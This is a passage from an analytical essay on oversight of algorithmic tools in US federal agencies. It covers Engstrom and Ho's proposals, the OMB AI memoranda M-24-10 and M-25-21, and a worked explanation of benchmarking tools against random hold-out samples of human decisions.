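The last factor is whether the tool serves adjudication or enforcement. People who claim benefits have good reason to know the method and criteria, and they may object to a faster process that omits a hearing. But if an agency publishes an enforcement algorithm, offenders may learn how to evade it. This concern is in tension with the argument about thresholds, because Engstrom and Ho illustrate that argument with a "high risk" flag in enforcement, where they think notice and comment is least suitable. An agency could perhaps ask the public how to weigh false positives against false negatives without publishing the features or the exact score.

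The argument for notice and comment is weaker for clustering than for any of Social Security's other tools. Clustering is used in adjudication, but it only suggests an order for cases that adjudicators already have and still decide themselves. The argument is stronger for QDD because the model determines who gets money early, even though people make the decisions. Social Security did put QDD through notice and comment, but the description it published was too general for anyone to work out which groups would gain.

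The need for notice and comment is least clear for Insight. Its use was voluntary when Engstrom and Ho described it, and judges could ignore its flags. But its checks apply the agency's reading of its own policy to the work of judges who are supposed to be independent, and Engstrom and Ho count effects on that independence as a reason for notice and comment. The case for requiring it would be strong if the agency made Insight compulsory. Engstrom and Ho concede that their factors are only guidance, and that requiring notice and comment for every algorithm would slow agencies down and leave their technology further behind that of private companies.

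### Broader remedies in court

Engstrom and Ho want benefits claimants to be able to get faults in the software corrected, as well as the decisions in their own cases. For example, a version of Insight might fail to detect a particular limitation, such as trouble with balance among people with chronic back pain. One claimant could then get the fault corrected for everyone with the same condition.

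For enforcement, Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the courts relax the *Chaney* presumption, or that courts be more willing to treat algorithms as rules and hear challenges before the agency enforces them. Congress could also provide for the legal fees of people whose lawsuits lead to a correction, so that a single claimant doesn't have to bear the cost.

Engstrom and Ho admit that more litigation would cause delay, take up scarce staff time and disrupt agencies' priorities. They also expect many bad algorithms to go unchallenged even after these reforms.

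### An oversight board

The board that Engstrom and Ho describe would sit within the agency, and Congress or the agency could create it. It would contribute to the agency's long-term plan for AI, check that tools comply with law and policy, and recommend changes to them. Its members could include the senior staff developing a tool, the agency's evaluation or data officer, academics, officials from other agencies, and representatives of outside groups such as disability rights organisations.

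Such a board could examine a tool before and after the agency adopts it, at less cost than rulemaking or a lawsuit. It could also look beyond the algorithm to how the agency collects information. Social Security holds much of its information about applicants, including their previous jobs, as free text, and agencies have spent heavily on software to interpret such text. A board might point out that changing the form would be cheaper in the long run. It could also check whether a tool disadvantages particular groups, or whether firms are trying to evade the tool by burying damaging disclosures in boilerplate.

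Engstrom and Ho hope above all that a board would help agencies learn. They held a roundtable attended by more than 20 officials, who valued hearing about one another's otherwise disconnected projects. Engstrom and Ho want boards to reward pilot projects whether or not they succeed, as the SEC did when it encouraged staff to experiment and fail.

However, a board would take time and money and might occupy the few people who know how to build the tools. Engstrom and Ho write, "The solution to bad bureaucracy is not necessarily more bureaucracy." Agencies with similar work, such as those that decide disability, immigration, Medicare and veterans' cases, could share a board. An agency may also be reluctant to show its mistakes to outsiders. But the most serious weakness is that the board may know little about how a tool performs in daily use. Engstrom and Ho's benchmarking proposal is meant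 to supply that information.

The board's membership is also a problem, because developers would help judge their own tools. The same board would both encourage AI and police it. It could only make recommendations, which the agency's leadership could ignore.

### Staff who ask for reasons

Some accountability may come from an agency's ordinary staff. The SEC's technologists told the research team that enforcement staff were often unpersuaded when the model for investment advisers gave only a "high risk" label. Staff wanted to know which part of a filing, often dozens of pages long, had led to the rating. Because staff were free to ignore the tools, the technologists had to persuade them, and so worked on making the models easier to explain. Engstrom and Ho call this a possible form of "internal" due process, in which colleagues rather than judges demand reasons.

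This check depends on staff being free to refuse to use the tools. If the SEC made the tools compulsory, or based its decisions mainly on their output, the technologists would have less need to persuade staff. The check is also one-sided, because staff question only the ratings they are asked to act on. An examiner who never receives a "low risk" adviser's file has no occasion to ask why the model didn't flag it.

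### What ACUS and the White House adopted

In December 2020, a few months after the article appeared, ACUS addressed internal oversight in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Statement 20), which draws on *Government by Algorithm* and on a report by Cary Coglianese. The non-binding statement advises agencies to set up internal procedures for approving an AI system at the start and overseeing it regularly afterwards, and to plan how to pay for this oversight and respond to what they learn. It also warns that staff who rely on a system reflexively may hand their discretion to its designer. Like Engstrom and Ho, ACUS accepts that adjudication may need more transparency than enforcement.

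In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to agencies, imposed binding duties in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. It required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer and most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems. Agencies using AI that affected people's rights or safety had until 1 December 2024 to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. An agency that had not done so had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

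M-24-10 added duties for AI that affected rights. Agencies had to check whether a system worked worse for some demographic groups, tell people when it contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative. They also had to consult affected communities. This was the closest equivalent to notice and comment on individual tools, but it was much weaker because an agency could consult people through a customer survey or by watching them use the system. The public had more say on the memorandum itself. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) records about 200 written submissions on the draft. But M-24-10 stated that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so it gave claimants no new grounds for a lawsuit.

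On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In the White House announcement (2025), the government's technology chief, Greg Barbaccia, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The new memorandum still kept much of the old structure, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises.

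That is a fair description of the offices and paperwork, since agencies still need a chief AI officer, an inventory, impact assessments, testing before use and an independent internal reviewer. But people affected by the tools lost some protection. The minimum practices in M-25-21 no longer include notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, a general right to choose a human alternative, or a separate test for differences between demographic groups. They still include human review and appeals. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from these practices if the chief AI officer approves them, which matters because some officials had already used pilots to keep tools out of court.

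M-25-21 also requires the larger agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired by an official at the level of deputy secretary. The requirement covers Social Security but not the SEC, which is not on the statutory list of larger agencies. The boards resemble the one that Engstrom and Ho proposed, but their members are all agency officials, including lawyers and specialists in privacy and civil rights. Engstrom and Ho suggested giving outsiders seats, while these boards only consult outside experts "as needed".

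The testing duties may not cover all the tools discussed in the article. They apply to "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. M-25-21 presumes that tools used to decide benefit claims qualify, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing. Social Security could argue that QDD only speeds up a claim and that Insight only provides feedback on a draft. Whether that argument holds would again depend on how much staff rely on the software.

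M-25-21 is probably still in force in late 2026, since it requires compliance plans from agencies every two years until 2036. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. It is unclear how well they comply. They must publish summaries of any waivers, but they have to show OMB their records only in periodic reviews, in the inventory or on request.

None of the three documents requires agencies to compare a tool with human decisions in a random sample of cases. ACUS comes close in noting that oversight "may require agencies to benchmark their systems against the status quo". M-24-10 called for measurable benefits and, for some systems, possibly a formal programme evaluation. Its opt-out would have left some cases to be decided without AI, but comparing them with the rest would have been unreliable because people who opt out may differ from those who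 don't. M-25-21 calls for agencies to set out a tool's expected benefits "as compared to existing agency processes", which they can do without running the two side by side.

### Internal law and an outside office

The legal scholar Amit Haim argues in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that such internal rules deserve more attention than lawsuits, because courts and legislatures influence agencies only at the margins and internal measures have often done more to make decisions accurate and consistent. Haim finds an "internal law" of algorithms emerging from federal guidance. Its principles include continuous evaluation, separate teams for developing and evaluating a tool, and procedures that account for the different mistakes people and machines make. But Haim, who wrote before M-24-10, considers this guidance vague, and much of it was not binding.

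Haim also describes how internal rules fail. Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its detention tool under pressure from its own officers, who favoured detention. This example complicates the idea of internal due process. SEC staff make a tool more accountable when they demand an explanation, but staff can also resist a tool because it limits their power. Incentives also affect how staff use a tool. People who screen calls to a child-protection hotline face a scandal if they dismiss a real case of abuse, but far less trouble if they send investigators to an innocent family. They may therefore override the model when it predicts low risk and seldom question it when it predicts high risk.

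For these reasons Haim leaves a role for outside law. It could fund expert boards, allow group lawsuits over systematic faults, and require agencies to disclose how they use and assess algorithms. Haim suggests that courts could defer more to agencies that have expert boards, though *Loper Bright* has since made this harder in disputes over what a statute means.

Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), a group based at Georgetown University, agree that accountability relies too much on courts, but they would put the overseer outside the agency. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, they propose an Office of Government Integrity with authority across agencies to oversee the government's technical systems and data and disclose misuse. They also propose a separate government information commission to make accountability more consistent.

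An outside office would be less affected by an agency's wish to hide its mistakes and could disclose what an internal board might keep quiet. But it would be further from the daily work of adjudicators and examiners and would need even more help to learn how they use a tool. Cohen and colleagues also say that at this stage they are less concerned with operating costs or obstacles in current law. That doesn't answer Engstrom and Ho's worry about where a new overseer would find enough people with the right skills.

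## Testing a tool against a random sample of human decisions

Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking to show agencies and their overseers how much a tool has changed decisions. Engineers already test a model on data they kept back while building it. Benchmarking applies the same idea to the whole process, including the staff who use the model's output:

1. The agency draws a hold-out set of cases at random.
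2. Staff decide those cases without the tool and the remaining cases with it.
3. The agency measures both sets in the same way, for example by counting errors, timing the work and comparing results for different groups.
4. It keeps, corrects or withdraws the tool depending on the difference.
5. It repeats the comparison later, because claimants, offenders and models change.

Because the hold-out set is a random sample of cases, the two sets should be alike except in the use of the tool. A difference between them that is too large to be due to chance is then good evidence of the tool's effect.

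Engstrom and Ho give three examples of such a test. The Social Security Administration would switch off Insight, which flags possible errors in draft decisions, for a random set of cases. SEC investigators would fully investigate some cases without seeing the risk scores. The third example is a prototype at the Patent and Trademark Office that searches for existing logos similar to a new one. The office would disable it for a random set of applications, and examiners would look for similar logos by hand. An applicant can make a change to an image that no person would notice but that stops the software from finding the logo it resembles. If examiners working by hand kept finding conflicts that the software missed, the office would have reason to suspect such tricks.

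The method doesn't require anyone to understand the model, so an agency can use it even when a vendor keeps the tool's details secret. It also keeps some staff in practice at deciding cases without the tool.

### Why the existing evidence is weak

Social Security compared staff who used its tools with staff who didn't, but use was voluntary. Branch chiefs at the Appeals Council decided whether to adopt clustering, a tool for choosing the order in which to work through similar cases. A chief who volunteers for a new system may already be paying more attention to delays and mistakes, so that branch might have improved anyway. Insight, another of the agency's tools, may also have had good results simply because its users were more motivated.

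The inspector general's audit, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), reports that the agency wanted Insight to improve the quality, consistency and timeliness of decisions. The auditors asked for measurable objectives, but these would not have fixed the comparison, because the agency could count errors precisely and still be comparing staff who were enthusiastic about using the tool with staff who were reluctant.

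The SEC had even less evidence for judging its model. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare the model's ratings of investment advisers with an investigator's independent reading of the same filings, particularly filings the model had not flagged.

Many reformers favour algorithmic impact assessments, in which an agency describes a tool's likely effects on people, usually before adopting it. Engstrom and Ho think these are useful but hard to do well, because nobody yet knows how the tool will behave in practice. An assessment can still identify the groups and harms that a later comparison should measure. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) extend the criticism to standard performance tests, audits and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. None of these methods has a control group, so they can't show what a tool caused.

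### How many cases it takes

Engstrom and Ho leave the size of the hold-out set open. A constructed example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, its staff make errors in 15% of them without a tool, and it hopes a tool will reduce this to 12%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of cases in each set is:

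n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.15 − 0.12)² ≈ 2,030

The agency would therefore hold out about 2% of its claims and check an equal number of tool-assisted decisions. If the tool works as hoped, the hold-out set will contain about 61 errors that the tool would have prevented, while the tool prevents roughly 2,900 among the other claims. If the tool does harm, the people in the hold-out set will be spared it. Detecting smaller effects takes many more cases, about 8,500 in each set for an improvement of 1.5 percentage points.

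The agency also needs a larger sample to measure the tool's effect on a particular group, since a tool can help claimants on average while harming some of them. For a group that makes up 10% of claimants, the same precision requires 2,030 held-out claims from that group alone, which means about 20,300 in a simple random draw. The agency could oversample the group instead, but about one in five of the group's claims would then be decided without the tool, compared with one in fifty elsewhere. If the tool is good, most of the claimants who go without its benefits would belong to the group the agency was worried about.

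The agency may find it easier to give the tool to some judges and not others. But one judge's cases tend to resemble each other, so the agency learns less from 50 cases decided by the same judge than from 50 decided by different judges. With 50 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.05 between errors in the same judge's cases, the agency must multiply its sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. It would need about 7,000 cases, from 140 judges, in each set.

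Randomising cases within each judge's docket avoids this penalty, but what a judge learns from Insight in some cases can affect how they decide the others. A judge who fixes a mistake that Insight flagged in the morning may look for the same mistake in the afternoon with the software switched off. The held-out decisions would then improve, and Insight would seem less useful than it is.

### Three objections

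Engstrom and Ho worry that reviewers may adapt to a tool. Judges trained on Insight might concentrate on the errors it flags and stop noticing others. The sample decided without the tool would then contain the same mistakes as the decisions made with it, and the agreement between them would be falsely reassuring. To guard against this, Engstrom and Ho would include people with substantial experience from before the tool arrived. That should work for some years, but once those people retire, the agency would have to train some staff without the tool.

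The next objection is that a good tool should be available for every case. Engstrom and Ho reply that this is most persuasive when an agency already has strong evidence that the tool works, which it rarely has at the start. The example supports them, since 61 errors is a small number to accept in order to learn whether a tool prevents thousands. Accepting those errors year after year is harder to justify once the agency knows the answer. It could then shrink the hold-out set, keeping enough cases to notice if performance changes.

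Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Staff who fear for their jobs might take unusual care over the held-out cases to make the tool look bad, while supporters might decide them carelessly or as they expect the tool would. Engstrom and Ho suggest having teams do the reviews, which makes cheating harder. They also argue that extra care may be welcome, because it uncovers errors that the agency can teach the tool to detect. That is true, but exceptionally careful decisions don't show how staff would normally have decided the cases, so the tool could look worse than the process it replaced.

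### When nobody knows the right answer

Benchmarking assumes that someone can recognise an error. Yet Engstrom and Ho quote Jerry Mashaw, a leading scholar of Social Security adjudication, who wrote that there is "no objective, external referent" for an accurate decision. They use his point against people who would evaluate an automated judge only by its results, but it is just as much a problem for benchmarking.

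Some measures don't depend on knowing the right answer. An agency can time decisions, count citations of regulations that don't exist, and see how widely grant rates vary between judges. That variation is enormous at Social Security, and reducing it would be a gain, but a tool could also reduce it by leading every judge to make the same mistake.

An agency could get closer to measuring accuracy by asking experienced adjudicators to re-decide a sample from both sets, without telling them which decisions had involved the tool. The "15% errors" in the example would then mean that the panel disagreed with 15% of the decisions. But if the panel applied the same policy checks as Insight, Insight would score well almost by definition. For disability claims, benchmarking can reliably measure how much a tool changes decisions, but whether the change is an improvement will often remain a matter of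 judgement.

In enforcement, by contrast, an adviser either has or hasn't broken the law, but the SEC won't know unless it investigates. Engstrom and Ho propose full investigations of "a subset of cases". If staff choose that subset from cases they have already opened, it will leave out offenders whom both staff and the model overlook. To include them, the SEC would have to draw names at random from all registered advisers, much as the IRS has audited taxpayers at random.

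Examining advisers at random would be expensive. If 2% of advisers were committing serious violations, examining 200 would uncover about four, assuming the examiners missed nothing, and would burden about 196 advisers who had no serious violations. Random checks are still feasible for the Form ADV model, because it rates a known list of advisers. They are a poor way to test ATLAS or ARTEMIS, because insider trading is probably so rare that a random sample of trades of affordable size would contain hardly any cases.

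### What trials and audits have found

Colorado's labor department worked with the US Department of Labor and Stanford's RegLab, a research group that Ho directs, to run a randomised test of a generative AI tool that helps staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Ho, Martin and Tagal report that the results were better than historical baselines and that reviewers liked the tool. The researchers had expected the tool to save time, but it saved none compared with the control group. It may have made reviewers more consistent with one another.

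An agency relying on past figures and user feedback would probably have called this tool a success. The trial is good evidence for Engstrom and Ho's argument that a comparison needs a control group, though it is only one trial of one tool. It took place at a state agency and had no permanent hold-out set, so it provides little evidence about whether a federal agency could maintain one for years.

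A 1989 federal experiment failed for a simpler reason. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Internal Revenue Service tested an "expert system" that gave help-line staff questions to ask taxpayers. Early results suggested that accuracy had risen by 21 percentage points. But congressional auditors found that the agency had not considered whether staff used the system properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further funding until the agency did more testing. A benchmarking trial would likewise need to record both whether staff have a tool and what they do with it.

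The same help line shows that an agency can measure human performance over a long period. Congressional auditors began testing its answers in the 1970s, and the tax agency, which disputed their methods, created its own system of test calls in 1988. In 2023, the agency reported that 91.4% of its answers on tax law were accurate. Anyone proposing to replace the staff with a chatbot could compare the chatbot's accuracy with that figure.

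State unemployment offices have no such figure. Ho and his co-authors found chatbots in 26 states and asked each one three questions. Only 14 gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to provide, and six on whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI. These did better but made a different kind of mistake. Florida's correctly stated that a claimant must have earned 1.5 times the wages of their best quarter, but then answered that $7,000 was not enough for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, when the rule requires only $4,500.

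The audit shows that many chatbots were unhelpful, but it can't show whether they were worse than the people answering the phones, because nobody had measured those people's accuracy. A Wisconsin tool that approved some delayed unemployment claims also lacks a comparable human error rate. The tool's projected error rate varied between 5.5% and 26.8% from week to week. The federal error measure for ordinary decisions was 29–33%, but that includes procedural faults such as inadequate explanations.

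### Who would make agencies do it

Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress could require benchmarking, or instruct courts to defer more to agencies that do it. The President could also order it. Courts could hold that a decision made with an untested tool is arbitrary and capricious, although few challengers can get a court to review an agency's tool. Agencies could also adopt benchmarking on their own, since some already review random samples of cases for quality. Engstrom and Ho doubt that many will, because agencies would rather advertise successes than look for failures.

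Later evidence supports that doubt. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to plan evaluations of their programmes but lets them choose which ones. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, and Ho, Martin and Tagal found none of them in its evaluation plan for 2025. Social Security's plan for that year doesn't mention evaluating AI. Money is part of the problem: the Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation.

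Even a willing agency would have to decide questions that Engstrom and Ho leave open, such as how often to repeat the comparison, who should review the cases, and who can order changes to a tool or withdraw it. The power to withdraw a tool may matter most, because an agency can run a well-designed trial and still ignore the result.

*Evaluation as Due Process* argues that the law already requires some evaluation. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit, and an agency that has never measured its tool's errors cannot say what that risk is. Such an agency may also violate the APA by ignoring an important aspect of the problem. Government purchasing rules also encourage agencies to test new products before buying them.

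But Ho and his co-authors admit that none of these laws contains an explicit duty to evaluate AI, and that courts hesitate to order studies under the APA. They say full randomised trials are not "always—or even often" required. This is more cautious than the 2020 article, which suggested that courts could reject decisions made with unbenchmarked tools. Ho and his co-authors fear that strict testing would penalise agencies for replacing human processes that nobody tests, and so keep bad processes in place. They would therefore match the test to the risk, using simple accuracy checks for software that digitises documents, and field experiments or randomised trials for software that decides claims. They would also give small pilots a safe harbour, which agencies could abuse by keeping tools at the pilot stage.

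In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes "deference to audit". An agency would keep a dossier on each important AI system, covering its purpose, data, performance, stress tests, monitoring and changes. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had met set standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. Engstrom and Ho had similarly suggested more deference for benchmarked systems, but Caputo doesn't list a human hold-out set among the dossier's contents. An agency might therefore earn deference without knowing whether its tool decides cases better than its staff did.

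The difference matters for automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. Caputo proposes monitoring how often officials override a tool and how quickly they approve its recommendations. An official who approves everything in seconds is not checking. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that staff are deferring or that the tool is usually right. A hold-out set helps to separate these explanations by showing what staff decide without a recommendation. Caputo would also require an agency to give notice when an update substantially changes a system's results or reasoning. It would make sense to draw a new hold-out set then, since the earlier comparison tested a different tool.
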